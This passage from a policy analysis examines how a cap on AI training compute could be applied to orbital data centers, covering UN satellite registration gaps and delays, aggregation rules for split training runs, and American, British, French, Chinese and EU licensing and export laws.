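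Turyshev thinks general computing for users on Earth could work in orbit only if, among other things, it needed little communication with the ground. Training meets that condition well. The text for the 10^24 FLOP run above would fill only several terabytes. The operator could send it up once and bring down a finished model of a few hundred gigabytes, while the heavy traffic would all be between satellites.

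The skeptics have the better case on cost and timing, at least until Starship flies far more often. Even if they are right, a pilot fleet might break a strict cap. Forethought estimates that 145 Starship launches could carry about 0.5 GW of computing. At that rate, four launches could carry a hundred satellites like AI1. Connected by fast commercial links, those satellites might complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two months. A fleet of that size would be much less likely to break a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

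### One training run, thousands of space objects

A register of space objects is a poor guide to orbital computing power. By Turyshev's count, one gigawatt of orbital computing could be supplied by 100,000 satellites of 10 kW, 10,000 of 100 kW or 1,000 of 1 MW, not counting spares and data-relay satellites. The number of registered objects could therefore vary a hundredfold for the same computing power.

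A single registered object could break the cap on its own, while a thousand satellites answering users' questions might never train anything. One of Starcloud's proposed 40 MW modules could power about 27,000 H100s and reach 10^24 FLOP in 26 hours.

If an operator registered 500 AI1 satellites in each of two countries and connected them all with very fast links, it could complete a training run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. Even if the logs were accurate, each country would find only 8 × 10^23 FLOP in its own satellites' logs, which is below a cap of 10^24.

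A cap would therefore need an aggregation rule that states which operations count toward the same total. The safest rule would count every operation that helped produce the model's parameters, whether the machine that performed it was on the ground or in orbit, and whoever owned or registered that machine. It would also have to count the operations used to train any earlier model from which training started. Otherwise, a developer could train to just below the limit on one fleet, copy the parameters to another fleet and continue training.

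States would also need a way to add up a run's total compute. The developer could give each run an identifying number and report its cumulative compute to every state of registry whose satellites take part. The operators could separately report how much computing they did under that number, and the states could compare the reports. If the states relied on the developer alone, it could hide a run's total by giving the two halves different numbers.

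Rules on cluster size need a different test, because they apply before anyone has trained a model. Lasers will connect all of SpaceX's satellites, so a regulator could read Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster as covering the whole constellation or only the satellites working on a particular job. A better rule would presume that satellites form one cluster if they can exchange data fast enough to train together, and let the operator prove otherwise. The necessary speed will fall as distributed training improves, so regulators would need to update the rule regularly.

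Governments that distrust the reports have one independent check, which is to estimate the size of a satellite's solar panels with the help of telescopes. Panel size limits the satellite's power and, given the efficiency of the best available chips, its computing. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, and Marcy assumes that panels convert 25% of it to electricity, so AI1's average computing load would need about 350 square meters of panels. Observers could use such estimates to show that a fleet described as a small demonstration was capable of a forbidden training run, but not to tell what its chips were doing.

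### Falling compute requirements

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in compute requirements, which is at the low end of the published estimates. Barnett puts the range at between 3 and 60 times a year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, it would take 10^24 in about four years at the slow rate and in less than 14 months at the fast one. At either rate, compute requirements would fall much faster than a satellite would lose chips.

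Some advanced models appear to need less training compute than outsiders thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. With ideal links, a thousand AI1 satellites would reach 10^26 FLOP in five weeks, so they would have enough raw computing power to train such models.

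The disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called it bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute, and that the important number is the compute at which dangerous abilities appear. His point is good, but it also means that nobody can choose a safe cap from the training totals of past models alone.

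Small fleets may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique improves efficiency by only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. An estimate based on the largest runs could therefore exaggerate how quickly a few satellites will catch up.

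Another response is to measure the model instead of the computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Such a limit would apply wherever the developer trained the model, and nobody would have to add up operations across satellites. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. A state of registry would also need access to the model, because it could not determine the loss from the satellite's power or chip count.

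Any measure has to work before training finishes. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the largest openly available models occupy about one terabyte. An operator could send a file of that size to a satellite in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Satellites too poorly connected to train a forbidden model together could therefore still each run one trained elsewhere.

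## What registration records show

To apply a training cap in orbit, a government would start by finding out which satellites exist and which state has jurisdiction over each. The main public source is the UN register. It covers most satellites, but entries often appear months after launch and contain almost nothing about computing.

### How complete the register is

UNOOSA estimated in early 2026 that states had registered about 85% of all the satellites, probes, landers, crewed spacecraft and space station elements ever launched into orbit or beyond. The share was higher in its 2023 study of registration, when UNOOSA counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000, or about 92%. Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026), which relies on the register for its launch charts, cites a UN estimate of 88%.

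Independent researchers found higher registration rates for older launches. For *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (2018), Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell compiled their own list of satellites from the US tracking catalog, published information and astronomical observations, and checked it against the UN's documents. They ended the list with 2014 launches so that slow governments would have more than two years to file. *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, later extended the count to 2016.

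| Source | Launches counted | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakhu and colleagues | 7,113 up to the end of 2014 | 6,728 by July 2017 | 94.6% |
| McDowell and colleagues | 7,575 up to the end of 2016 | 7,106 by December 2017 | 93.8% |
| UNOOSA | Almost 17,000 up to 2023 | 15,550 | About 92% |
| UNOOSA | All up to early 2026 | Not stated | About 85% |

When one country launches a satellite on behalf of another, Our World in Data attributes it to the second country. It also counts a joint launch once for each country involved. Its national totals therefore do not show how many satellites are on each state's register.

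### How late entries arrive

States are to provide information under the Registration Convention "as soon as practicable", and they interpret this loosely. The United States wrote to the UN about its January 2025 launches on April 25, and the UN issued the document on June 18. It wrote about its May and June 2025 launches on September 29, and the UN issued that document on December 23.

Other countries have been slower. Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually registered a satellite within one or two years of launch, if they registered it at all, but that about 140 entries came ten or more years late. Russia did not submit data for some months of 2011 until August 2014. The researchers argue that in the age of the internet, "as soon as practicable" should mean hours or days.

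Such delays matter for a cap because a hundred satellites like SpaceX's AI1 might exceed a strict training limit in about two months. They could do so before they appeared in the register, although tracking networks would have detected them long before they were registered.

Delay probably also explains much of the recent fall in the registered share. Operators launched a record 4,434 satellites in 2025, 65% more than the year before, according to the Satellite Industry Association's figures in *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026). UNOOSA (2026) reported 2,636 registrations that year, also a record, but some were for satellites from earlier years. If roughly 25,000 objects have now flown, a 15% gap is about 3,750 objects. At the 2025 launch rate, a five-month delay in registration would leave about 1,850 satellites off the register at any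 time, or about half the gap, and an eight-month delay would leave about 2,950, or about four-fifths.

### Satellites that nobody registers

The rest of the gap consists of satellites that may never be registered. Jakhu and colleagues examined 326 satellites whose registration was more than two years overdue and assigned each to a country, mainly by ownership. The United States had 114, China 34 and Russia, including the former Soviet Union, 27. In an earlier count of launches up to 2013, McDowell found that the United States, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia had the most unregistered satellites.

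Most of these omissions look like carelessness or confusion. The United States forgot to register any of the launches it should have for September 2013, and the European Space Agency did the same for 2011 and 2012. Another 33 satellites belonged to countries, including Singapore, Iran and Switzerland, that had never registered any. Jakhu and colleagues classified only 17 omissions as probably deliberate, including two Soviet weapons tests and a Chinese military satellite.

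For orbital data centers, a more worrying group is the 51 satellites that went unregistered because of confusion or disagreement over who should register them. Protostar 1, for example, belonged to the American subsidiary of a Bermuda-based company and flew on a French launch in 2008. None of the three registered it. Most of the 51 belonged to the international organizations Intelsat and Inmarsat, but company structures like Protostar's are common, and a data center whose owner, builder and operator are in different countries could go unregistered for the same reason. Commercial satellites have long had this problem. *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations* (Lala, 2008) found that about 15% of geostationary satellites launched by the end of 2007 were unregistered, mainly those of commercial operators and of countries outside the Convention.

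A state can also register a satellite misleadingly. Jakhu and colleagues describe five secret American satellites that appear in the US catalog as debris, though observers have seen them maneuvering. The United States registered four of them as debris and did not register the fifth. A large orbital data center would be hard to hide this way, because its solar panels would look nothing like debris through a telescope.

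### A Starlink entry

The first satellite listed in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025) is a Starlink satellite. This is its whole entry:

| Item | Starlink-33932 |
|---|---|
| International designation | 2025-091A |
| Date of launch | May 2, 2025 |
| Location of launch | US Air Force Eastern Test Range |
| Nodal period | 94.26 minutes |
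| Inclination | 43 degrees |
| Apogee | 483 km |
| Perigee | 482 km |
| General function | C |
| Date of decay | None |

"C", one of five codes that the United States uses, covers "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications". Amazon's Kuiper internet satellites have this code, as does an American military satellite that Jakhu and colleagues identify as a photographic spy satellite. An orbital data center would probably get it too.

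The entry contains no information about computing. An inspector could use the designation to match the satellite with other catalogs, and the name to guess that SpaceX operates it. The orbital figures give the size, shape and tilt of the orbit but not the satellite's position along it, so the inspector would need tracking data to point a telescope at it.

Even the orbit is a poor clue to whether a satellite is a data center. Starcloud-1 carries an H100 and would benefit from almost constant sunlight, but its orbit is similar to that of Starlink-33932, which passes through the Earth's shadow every time it circles the planet. *In-The-Sky.org*'s page *Spacecraft information* lists Starcloud-1 at an inclination of about 45 degrees and an average height of 513 km. An American entry for Starcloud-1 in the usual format could therefore look almost identical to the one for Starlink-33932.

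Starcloud-1 launched in November 2025, too late to be included in this UN document. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in a public satellite database, lists the satellite's H100 chip and describes what Starcloud wants to test. An unofficial catalog can therefore be more informative about a satellite's computing than the official register, at least when the operator wants publicity.

The same UN document includes three American military satellites launched in November 2022, USA 546, 547 and 548. The United States had not reported them before and described them only as having been "identified after the last report". A government that joined a cap would need to report its satellites much sooner.

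The United States also notes in the document that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for every object it registers. There is little doubt that it is one for a Starlink satellite that an American company launched from Florida. But because only a launching State may register a space object, an operator or another government might cite this disclaimer to dispute American jurisdiction over other satellites.

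The UN does not check the information that states submit for registration. In 2013 North Korea registered a satellite that it said would survey crops and forests, and Jakhu and colleagues found no sign that the Secretary-General inquired about it before recording it. They find nothing in the Convention that authorizes the UN to question a state's submission. According to McDowell's *Complications*, China also mistakenly registered a satellite from 1974 that never reached space.

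### Satellites sold in orbit

Registration becomes more confusing when a satellite is sold, because the buyer's state may not have taken part in the launch, in which case it has no right to register the satellite.

Britain and China avoided this problem with three Hong Kong communications satellites, AsiaSat 1, Apstar 1 and Apstar 1A, which Britain had registered before the handover. Britain told the UN that from July 1, 1997, the satellites were no longer on its register and that it was no longer their state of registry under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. China sent a similar notice adding them to its own register. China was already one of their Launching States, so the transfer fit the Convention. But Jakhu and colleagues think that another satellite, AsiaSat 3, went unregistered because neither government took on the task.

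These transfers followed a change of sovereignty, not a sale, but they show how easily states can move a satellite outside a cap. If the old state of registry had joined the cap and the new one had not, two letters to the UN would be enough to end the member's jurisdiction under Article VIII. The cap could prevent this by forbidding members to transfer a data center to another state's register unless that state promised to apply the same limit.

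In 1996 a Swedish company bought the British television satellite Marcopolo 1, which an American rocket had put into orbit. Sweden was not a Launching State, but *Complications* records that the registration moved there in 1999. Jakhu and colleagues suggest that we can assume Sweden took on that status, since no rule seems to stop a state from volunteering for it if nobody objects. This solution puts jurisdiction and supervision in the same country, although it stretches the Convention's definition of a Launching State.

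The Netherlands accepted responsibility and jurisdiction for the satellites NSS-6 and NSS-7 in 2003 but refused to register them with the UN. The American company Lockheed Martin built them for New Skies Satellites, a Dutch company, and they were launched from French territory in 2002. In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003), the Dutch government argued that New Skies had received the satellites only after people outside Dutch jurisdiction had launched them and put them in position.

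That argument is weak for these two satellites. *Lost in Space*, on the Blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out that New Skies had ordered them and that Lockheed Martin publicly described NSS-6 as built for New Skies. On that view, New Skies procured the launches, so the Netherlands was a Launching State. Delivery terms should not decide whether a state must register a satellite, because any buyer could arrange to take ownership in orbit.

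The Dutch position is much stronger for NSS 513, which the international organization Intelsat launched in 1988 and operated for years. Flight International reported that Intelsat transferred five working satellites, including this one, to New Skies as part of its move toward privatization. In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 18 February 2004* (2004), the Netherlands again accepted responsibility and claimed jurisdiction, although no state had registered the satellite. It also reported that the satellite had left geostationary orbit by July 2003 for an orbit about 450 to 520 km higher.

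*Lost in Space* proposes that the state providing the launch should register a satellite unless another Launching State agrees to do so. Because only a few countries can launch large satellites, nearly every orbital data center would then start with an identifiable state of registry, which would help in applying a training cap. The rule would not address later sales, however, and the state providing the launch might have no authority over the operator. The article also says that countries with launch industries are unlikely to accept a binding amendment, and suggests a General Assembly resolution instead.

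### The 2007 recommendations

The UN General Assembly had already tried to improve registration with resolution 62/101 in December 2007. When a satellite comes under new supervision, the resolution recommends that the state of registry, in cooperation with the appropriate state under Article VI, consider reporting the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any change of orbital position or function. If the satellite has no state of registry, the appropriate state could report this information alone. The Dutch notes on the New Skies satellites had taken much the same approach several years earlier.

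The resolution is less useful against late registration because it doesn't set a deadline. It does urge countries outside the Convention to join and to submit information voluntarily until they do, and it asks launch companies to tell their customers to contact the right governments.

States seem to follow the easy recommendations. The American submission for May and June 2025 uses the recommended international designators and units. It does not add the useful information about each satellite's function that states are invited to provide, and it lists "None" under its heading for additional information.

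Reporting on changes of ownership is patchier. Britain and Germany recently completed a transfer between their registers, and Britain reported it to the UN. But the communications satellite SES-3 belonged to its parent company's British subsidiary when it launched in 2011, then passed to an American subsidiary, and Jakhu and colleagues found that neither country had registered it or explained why not. The resolution advising Launching States to agree on registration together was already more than three years old and had no visible effect in this case.

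### Could the register carry compute data?

Adding a column for processors would be legally simple. The harder problems are scale, timing and secrecy.

If SpaceX built its full constellation of a million satellites and replaced each after five years, the United States would have to register 200,000 a year, 76 times as many objects as UNOOSA registered from all countries in 2025. Many of the satellites would have the same design, so a state could describe each design once and list the satellites that use it. It would also need to list the links between satellites, because a cap applies to what they can do together. Those links can change every few minutes, while the register might take months to record a new satellite.

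Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The Convention provides "full and open access" to the UN register, so any chip data that states added would be public. Jakhu and colleagues reported in 2018 that no party had ever described a satellite as having a military function, although many satellites have one. Governments that will not disclose a satellite's military function are unlikely to publish the computing power of a military data center, and companies would object to revealing their hardware details to competitors.

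The members of the cap would do better to keep compute data in their own confidential database and use the UN register as an index. Each declaration could include the satellite's international designation, so inspectors could check the declaration against the public entry and notice registered satellites that had not been declared. Members would still need tracking data to find satellites that were neither registered nor declared.

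Current United Nations work concerns sharing information on space activities more generally. At the 2026 session of the Legal Subcommittee, a working group reported general agreement on a draft template for information that states provide under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, and it plans to finish the template at the next session. The group also had a paper from the UN secretariat on a possible repository for this information. The template would make it easier for a state to report that a satellite trains AI models, but would not require the state to do so. UNOOSA has also released a toolkit to help governments with registration, which might reduce accidental omissions.

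Jakhu and colleagues propose an international system to verify registrations, using Earth observation satellites to monitor launch sites and a shared data center to pool countries' observations. This could detect an undeclared launch, but not undeclared chips on board.

### Registration and real supervision

A register entry is weak evidence that a state supervises the satellite. The Starlink entry lists no regulator, license number or inspection date. A foreign ministry could submit the same entry whether another agency audited the operator every week or never contacted it after launch.

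A missing entry also does not prove that no state claims authority, as the New Skies satellites showed. Britain keeps a separate list for some of the satellites it has licensed but not registered with the UN. According to the UK Space Agency's *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021), these include satellites whose several Launching States have agreed that another country will register them. An inspector who relied on the UN register alone would miss Britain's authority over the operators of these satellites.

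To find out whether a state is supervising a data center, other governments would have to look at the license it issued, the reports it requires from the operator and what it does when those reports are wrong.

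## What national licenses require of orbital data centers

The United States has licensed one constellation of orbital data centers, SpaceX's Starmind. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, issued the license on November 25, 2026, for up to a million satellites. The license covers the satellites' radios, deployment schedule and disposal. No training cap was in force, so the FCC had no limit to enforce. But the statutes behind such licenses show which governments could add a limit under their existing powers.

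### The Starmind license

SpaceX applied in January 2026 for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km high. Its reply to critics that March, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), presented the constellation as a way to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity". The FCC's order is only 14 pages long, according to Boucher's *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (2026). It permits six bands of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's description of the application as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", with conditions.

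Strictly speaking, the FCC granted SpaceX the use of two ranges of radio frequencies. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that Starmind satellites will normally communicate by laser with Starlink satellites, with radio as a backup for checking a satellite's condition, tracking it and sending it commands. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that SpaceX may not use these frequencies for routine data. SpaceX must also tolerate interference from other operators and immediately suspend any transmission that causes them harmful interference.

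The license therefore covers the satellite's emergency radio but not the laser links it uses for ordinary work, because the FCC's powers concern radio. The FCC does license the radio links between Starlink and the ground, so customers' data would still pass through equipment it regulates.

The FCC deferred part of its decision on what happens to dead satellites. It normally requires satellites in these orbits to reenter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their missions. SpaceX wants the option of leaving some of the higher ones in disposal orbits around the Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC accepted the company's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. The other four bands start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must apply for a license modification with a final debris plan before it puts satellites there. Canales points out that SpaceX's layout places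 nearly all the satellites above 600 km. So the company will have to return to the FCC before it can build most of the constellation, which would give the government an opportunity to raise new concerns.

SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. These deadlines set minimums, meant to stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use, so SpaceX may launch thousands of satellites before the first deadline. The company did not have to post a bond that it would forfeit for missing a deadline. The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, so it could run until 2048. If satellites last five years, one license could cover three generations of chips.

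Twice a year, SpaceX must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often its operators acted to avoid a close approach. The FCC could in principle add a question about computing to these reports, but a forbidden training run lasting two months could start and finish between two reports, too early for either to help stop it.

Amazon's satellite internet business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to deny the application, citing radio interference, crowded orbits, debris and harm to astronomy. The FCC denied all three petitions. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC ruled effects on the environment and astronomy outside its jurisdiction. The FCC also declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. The Secure World Foundation, a space sustainability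 nonprofit, told the FCC that such constellations raise new "governance considerations", but the review it requested was about interference, launches, reentries and dark skies.

The astronomers replied that the FCC should consider their field "in the absence of another licensing agency that can take these concerns into account". A supporter of a training cap could make the same argument, since no American agency reviews what a satellite computes.

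The conditions that GeekRadar, CircleID and EconoTimes describe cover radio, deployment, debris and reporting. None limits or monitors the satellites' computing, and none of the articles mentions Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. News reports can miss a minor condition, but a limit on AI training would have been hard to overlook. It would also have conflicted with the FCC's view of Starmind, which the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed as "computing infrastructure needed to power America's leadership and growth".

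### Could the FCC limit training?

Under the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC grants a radio license if it serves the public interest, and may attach conditions. The FCC has interpreted this power broadly before, adopting general debris rules for satellites in 2004 and the five-year disposal rule in 2022, although the Act does not mention space debris. It reasoned that debris threatens other satellites, including those that provide the communications it regulates.

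A training limit would be much further from the FCC's usual work than the debris rules are, and even those drew objections. In 2022, leaders of the House Science Committee questioned whether Congress had given the FCC authority for the five-year rule. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so a court would now decide whether "public interest" in a radio statute extends to AI training. The Starmind order would help an operator that sued. If harm to telescopes from sunlight reflected off a satellite is outside the FCC's jurisdiction, the size of an AI model trained aboard it presumably is too.

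The FCC has also been reducing its own discretion. It is replacing its traditional licensing process with what it calls a "licensing assembly line", which sets clear criteria for when an application serves the public interest and reserves closer review for exceptional circumstances. An official who wanted to add a training limit would have to explain why a data center was exceptional.

The FCC's position would be much stronger if the United States ratified a treaty containing a cap. Section 316 of the Communications Act allows the FCC to modify a license to serve the public interest or to bring about fuller compliance with the Act or "any treaty ratified by the United States." The FCC must give the license holder written notice and at least 30 days to protest. The section doesn't distinguish between satellites on the ground and in orbit, so the FCC could modify a license after launch.

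This power has two limits. First, courts have held that "modify" does not cover fundamental changes to a license. A training limit would leave SpaceX's radio rights intact, but the company could argue that it took away the satellites' main use. Second, the section refers to ratified treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president who joined a cap by executive agreement, without the Senate, would have to rely on the vaguer public-interest ground or ask Congress for a statute.

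Radio licenses can be detailed enough for this purpose. When the FCC authorized Reflect Orbital, which plans to use mirrors in orbit to reflect sunlight to the ground at night, it required the company to use only coordinated ground stations in certain frequency bands and to send an updated list within ten business days of any change. An orbital data center could report changes to its processors or its connections to other satellites on the same schedule.

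Links between satellites will matter if a training run uses satellites licensed by different countries. In the order setting out its new satellite rules, the FCC also opened further proceedings on subjects including links between American-licensed and foreign-licensed satellites. It could sensibly use those proceedings to require American operators to find out whose computers their satellites are connecting to, though it is unlikely to do so on its own initiative.

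### The other American agencies

Two more agencies license parts of a private space mission.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries, and reviews the payload before it approves a launch. It consults other departments and considers public safety, national security, foreign policy and US international obligations. The FAA asks for the payload's owner and operator, its orbit and its intended operations throughout its life. A data center's launch application should disclose that the satellite will do computing, although "AI data processing" might be a sufficient description.

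If the United States had joined a cap, the FAA could reasonably ask whether launching a particular cluster would breach it. FAA regulations leave the aspects of a payload that the FCC and the Commerce Department regulate to those agencies, and neither regulates computing. But under the launch statute, the FAA's power to stop a payload on policy grounds is clearest when the payload needs no other license. An orbital data center needs an FCC license, so an operator could challenge a refusal on that basis.

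A more basic weakness is that the payload review ends at launch, and the FAA does not supervise satellites in orbit. If an operator changed its software after launch and began to train models instead of running them, the FAA would have no license to amend. The FAA can also review a class of similar payloads together, which makes sense for thousands of identical satellites but means that the agency might not examine each new batch.

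The Commerce Department licenses private satellites that observe the Earth. The governing statute requires operators to preserve national security and comply with the international obligations of the United States. For some licensees, the department can also order temporary limits on collecting or distributing images after a satellite is in orbit. This is the nearest American precedent for a training limit, because the government regulates what the satellite does with information as well as where it flies. However, a data center that only processes another company's images doesn't need this license, which is required only if it carries its own sensors.

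| Agency | What it licenses | What it can learn about computing | Power over a satellite after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | Radio links, with conditions on debris and deployment | Whatever its conditions require the operator to report | Can modify the license |
| FAA | Launch and reentry, with a review of the payload | The intended operations, before launch | None while the satellite is in orbit |
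| Commerce Department | Observation of the Earth | Little, unless the satellite carries sensors | Can restrict imaging under some licenses |

No agency has a general duty to authorize and supervise whatever a private spacecraft does in orbit. Montgomery and her opponents disagree about whether this gap breaches Article VI. An orbital data center is a less obvious example of the gap than a Moon base, because the government could cite the FCC's license and regular reports as supervision. But the FCC considers several of the satellites' effects outside its responsibility, so its supervision is at best partial.

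Proposals to fill the gap have repeatedly raised the same dispute over how much discretion officials should have. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed the American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act, which would have had the Commerce Department certify private space missions, but it never became law. The bill would have been a poor basis for a training limit because it told the government to interpret its treaty obligations in the way that restricts companies least. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed dividing new activities between two departments. The Transportation Department would have handled crewed flights and the movement of people and goods, and the Commerce Department would have handled most uncrewed missions, probably including data centers.

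In August 2025, President Trump issued an executive order giving the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a process for authorizing individual missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern. The order was meant to make approval quicker and more predictable for companies. Even so, a mission authorization would suit a training cap better than a radio license would, because it would concern the whole activity. Its usefulness would depend on whether the department could refuse or amend an authorization to comply with a later treaty, and on whether it treated data centers as a new activity or decided that FCC rules already covered them.

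### Britain and France

British law would need the least change. The Outer Space Act 1986 applies to British people and companies carrying on space activities abroad, while the Space Industry Act 2018 covers activities from Britain. The 1986 Act lets the government attach any conditions it thinks fit to a license. The Act's examples include inspecting the licensee's facilities, testing its equipment, and requiring it to operate without putting Britain in breach of its international obligations. A minister could use these powers to forbid training above a set amount of compute and to demand the operator's logs.

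The Act also lets the government vary, suspend or revoke a license after launch without the holder's consent if the holder has broken a condition, or if the change is necessary for public health, national security or compliance with an international obligation. If Britain joined a cap in 2030, it could use the international obligation ground to add the limit to a license it had granted in 2027. Without a cap, it would need to show that a training run threatened national security.

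France's 2008 space operations law requires authorization to launch an object, have it launched or control it in orbit. The government can attach conditions to protect people, property, public health and the environment, to serve national defense, or to ensure that France honors its international commitments. This list is narrower than Britain's "such conditions as he thinks fit". Officials would have to justify a training limit on safety or defense grounds unless France had joined a treaty setting a cap, which they could then cite.

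The French government can give instructions to an operator at any time in the interests of safety, health or the environment. It can also suspend or withdraw an authorization if the operation threatens defense interests or France's international commitments. The law therefore allows changes after launch, but the clearest remedy for breaching a cap is severe. Suspending an operator's authorization to control a satellite is awkward because somebody must still steer it away from collisions. A compute condition in the original authorization, with a clause that updates the limit, would be easier to enforce.

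Under French law, an operator also needs permission to transfer control of an authorized satellite, and a French company needs permission to take control of a satellite that France has not authorized. The government could therefore refuse to let a data center pass to a buyer the cap does not cover, a power that registration alone does not give it.

### China and the European Union

China has long regulated commercial launches through interim measures from 2002 instead of a general space statute. To get a permit, applicants must show that the project will not endanger national security, harm national interests or violate the country's foreign policy or the international conventions it has joined. The measures apply to launches from China and to Chinese-owned satellites launched elsewhere. If China accepted a treaty cap on AI training, its officials could refuse a permit on that ground without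 new legislation.

The published rules cover launch in much more detail than operations afterward. That may matter less in China than elsewhere, because the state has other ways to influence operators. The provincial government of Zhejiang helped set up Zhejiang Lab, the research institute behind the Three-Body Computing Constellation, and could presumably give it instructions without amending a license. But foreign governments would find such informal control harder to check than a published condition with a reporting duty. Countries that joined a cap would want China to show how it supervised its satellites, as well as promise that it did.

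The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules on safety, resilience (chiefly cybersecurity) and environmental sustainability, most of which would apply from 2030. It would also cover non-EU operators that provide space services or data in the EU. If it becomes law in that form, an American or Chinese company serving the EU could not avoid these rules just by registering its satellites at home.

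This reach would be useful for a training cap, but none of the proposal's three subjects includes the amount of computing a satellite may do. A regulator could ask a data center to secure its computers against hackers and calculate its environmental footprint, and still have no basis for asking how large a model it was training. It is also unclear whether computing for customers on Earth counts as a service the proposal covers, since its drafters were thinking mainly of communications, navigation and observation. To cap training, the EU would have to amend the proposal or put the limit in its AI legislation.

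| System | Could a regulator add a compute limit under existing law? | Could it do so after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Doubtful for the FCC without a ratified treaty or a new statute | Yes, if the FCC has the power at all; operators may protest |
| Britain | Yes | Yes, for national security or an international obligation |
| France | Yes, for national defense or an international commitment | Yes, mainly by suspending or withdrawing the authorization |
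| China | Probably, through the launch permit | Unclear in the published rules, but likely in practice |
| EU Space Act, as proposed | No | No |

Accepting a cap would strengthen the regulator's authority in each of the four countries, because the licensing law or its regulations already refer to international obligations. British and French regulators could act under broad space statutes, but American regulators would have to apply the limit through laws about radio, launches and photographs.

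### Why a launch is not an export

Draft agreements on AI would track advanced chips whenever they change hands or move. The United States already controls exports of such chips, but sending them to orbit does not require an export license. Under the American launch statute, a payload is not an export merely because someone launches it, and the Commerce Department's export regulations likewise exclude launching an item into space from their definition of an export.

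Starcloud's satellite left from Florida, for example, so putting its H100 into orbit was not an export under these rules. The same would be true of ten thousand newer chips on a Starmind launch from Texas. The rule is reasonable for ordinary satellites, since an American company that launches its own machine has not handed it to a foreigner. But it means the export control system does not automatically record how much computing power leaves the Earth. To treat launches like other chip movements under a cap, Congress would have to change the statute or create a separate notification duty.

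Taking the satellite to a launch site abroad is an export. Whether it needs a license depends on the hardware, the destination and the recipients. If it does, the Commerce Department can attach conditions that could restrict how the chips are used later. An operator that launches domestically avoids this step.

The rules also cover some changes of hands in orbit. For most commercial satellites under the Commerce Department's control, a person in the United States makes an export by transferring the satellite's registration, control or ownership to a person in, or a national of, a country under an American arms embargo. China, Russia and Iran are on that list. Any one of the three kinds of transfer is enough, so an American operator couldn't avoid the rule by keeping legal ownership while a Chinese company took over the controls. If the satellite went first to a buyer in a friendly country,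 a later transfer to one of the listed countries would still count as a reexport. (A few military and other sensitive satellites come under the State Department's stricter rules, which treat a transfer to any foreign person as an export.)

Because the embargo list was not designed for a training cap, a company could move its satellites to the register of a small country that is not under embargo and has no interest in AI regulation, and the move would not count as an export under this provision. A close American ally could also stay outside the cap. To be useful, the rule would need a second list of countries that had not agreed to apply the cap. The Commerce Department has broad authority to revise its regulations, so adding this list would probably be one of the easier changes for the United States to make.

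American export law has mainly controlled the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, but a foreign developer who rents processors on an American satellite to train a model receives none of the chips. Under Commerce Department guidance from May 2025, an American provider may need a license if it knows that a model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, was meant to give the department clearer power over remote use. This power would suit orbital computing because nearly all its customers are remote.

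### Laws that follow the developer

AI laws can avoid many of these problems by regulating the company that makes a model, wherever it does the training. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even if they are based elsewhere. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

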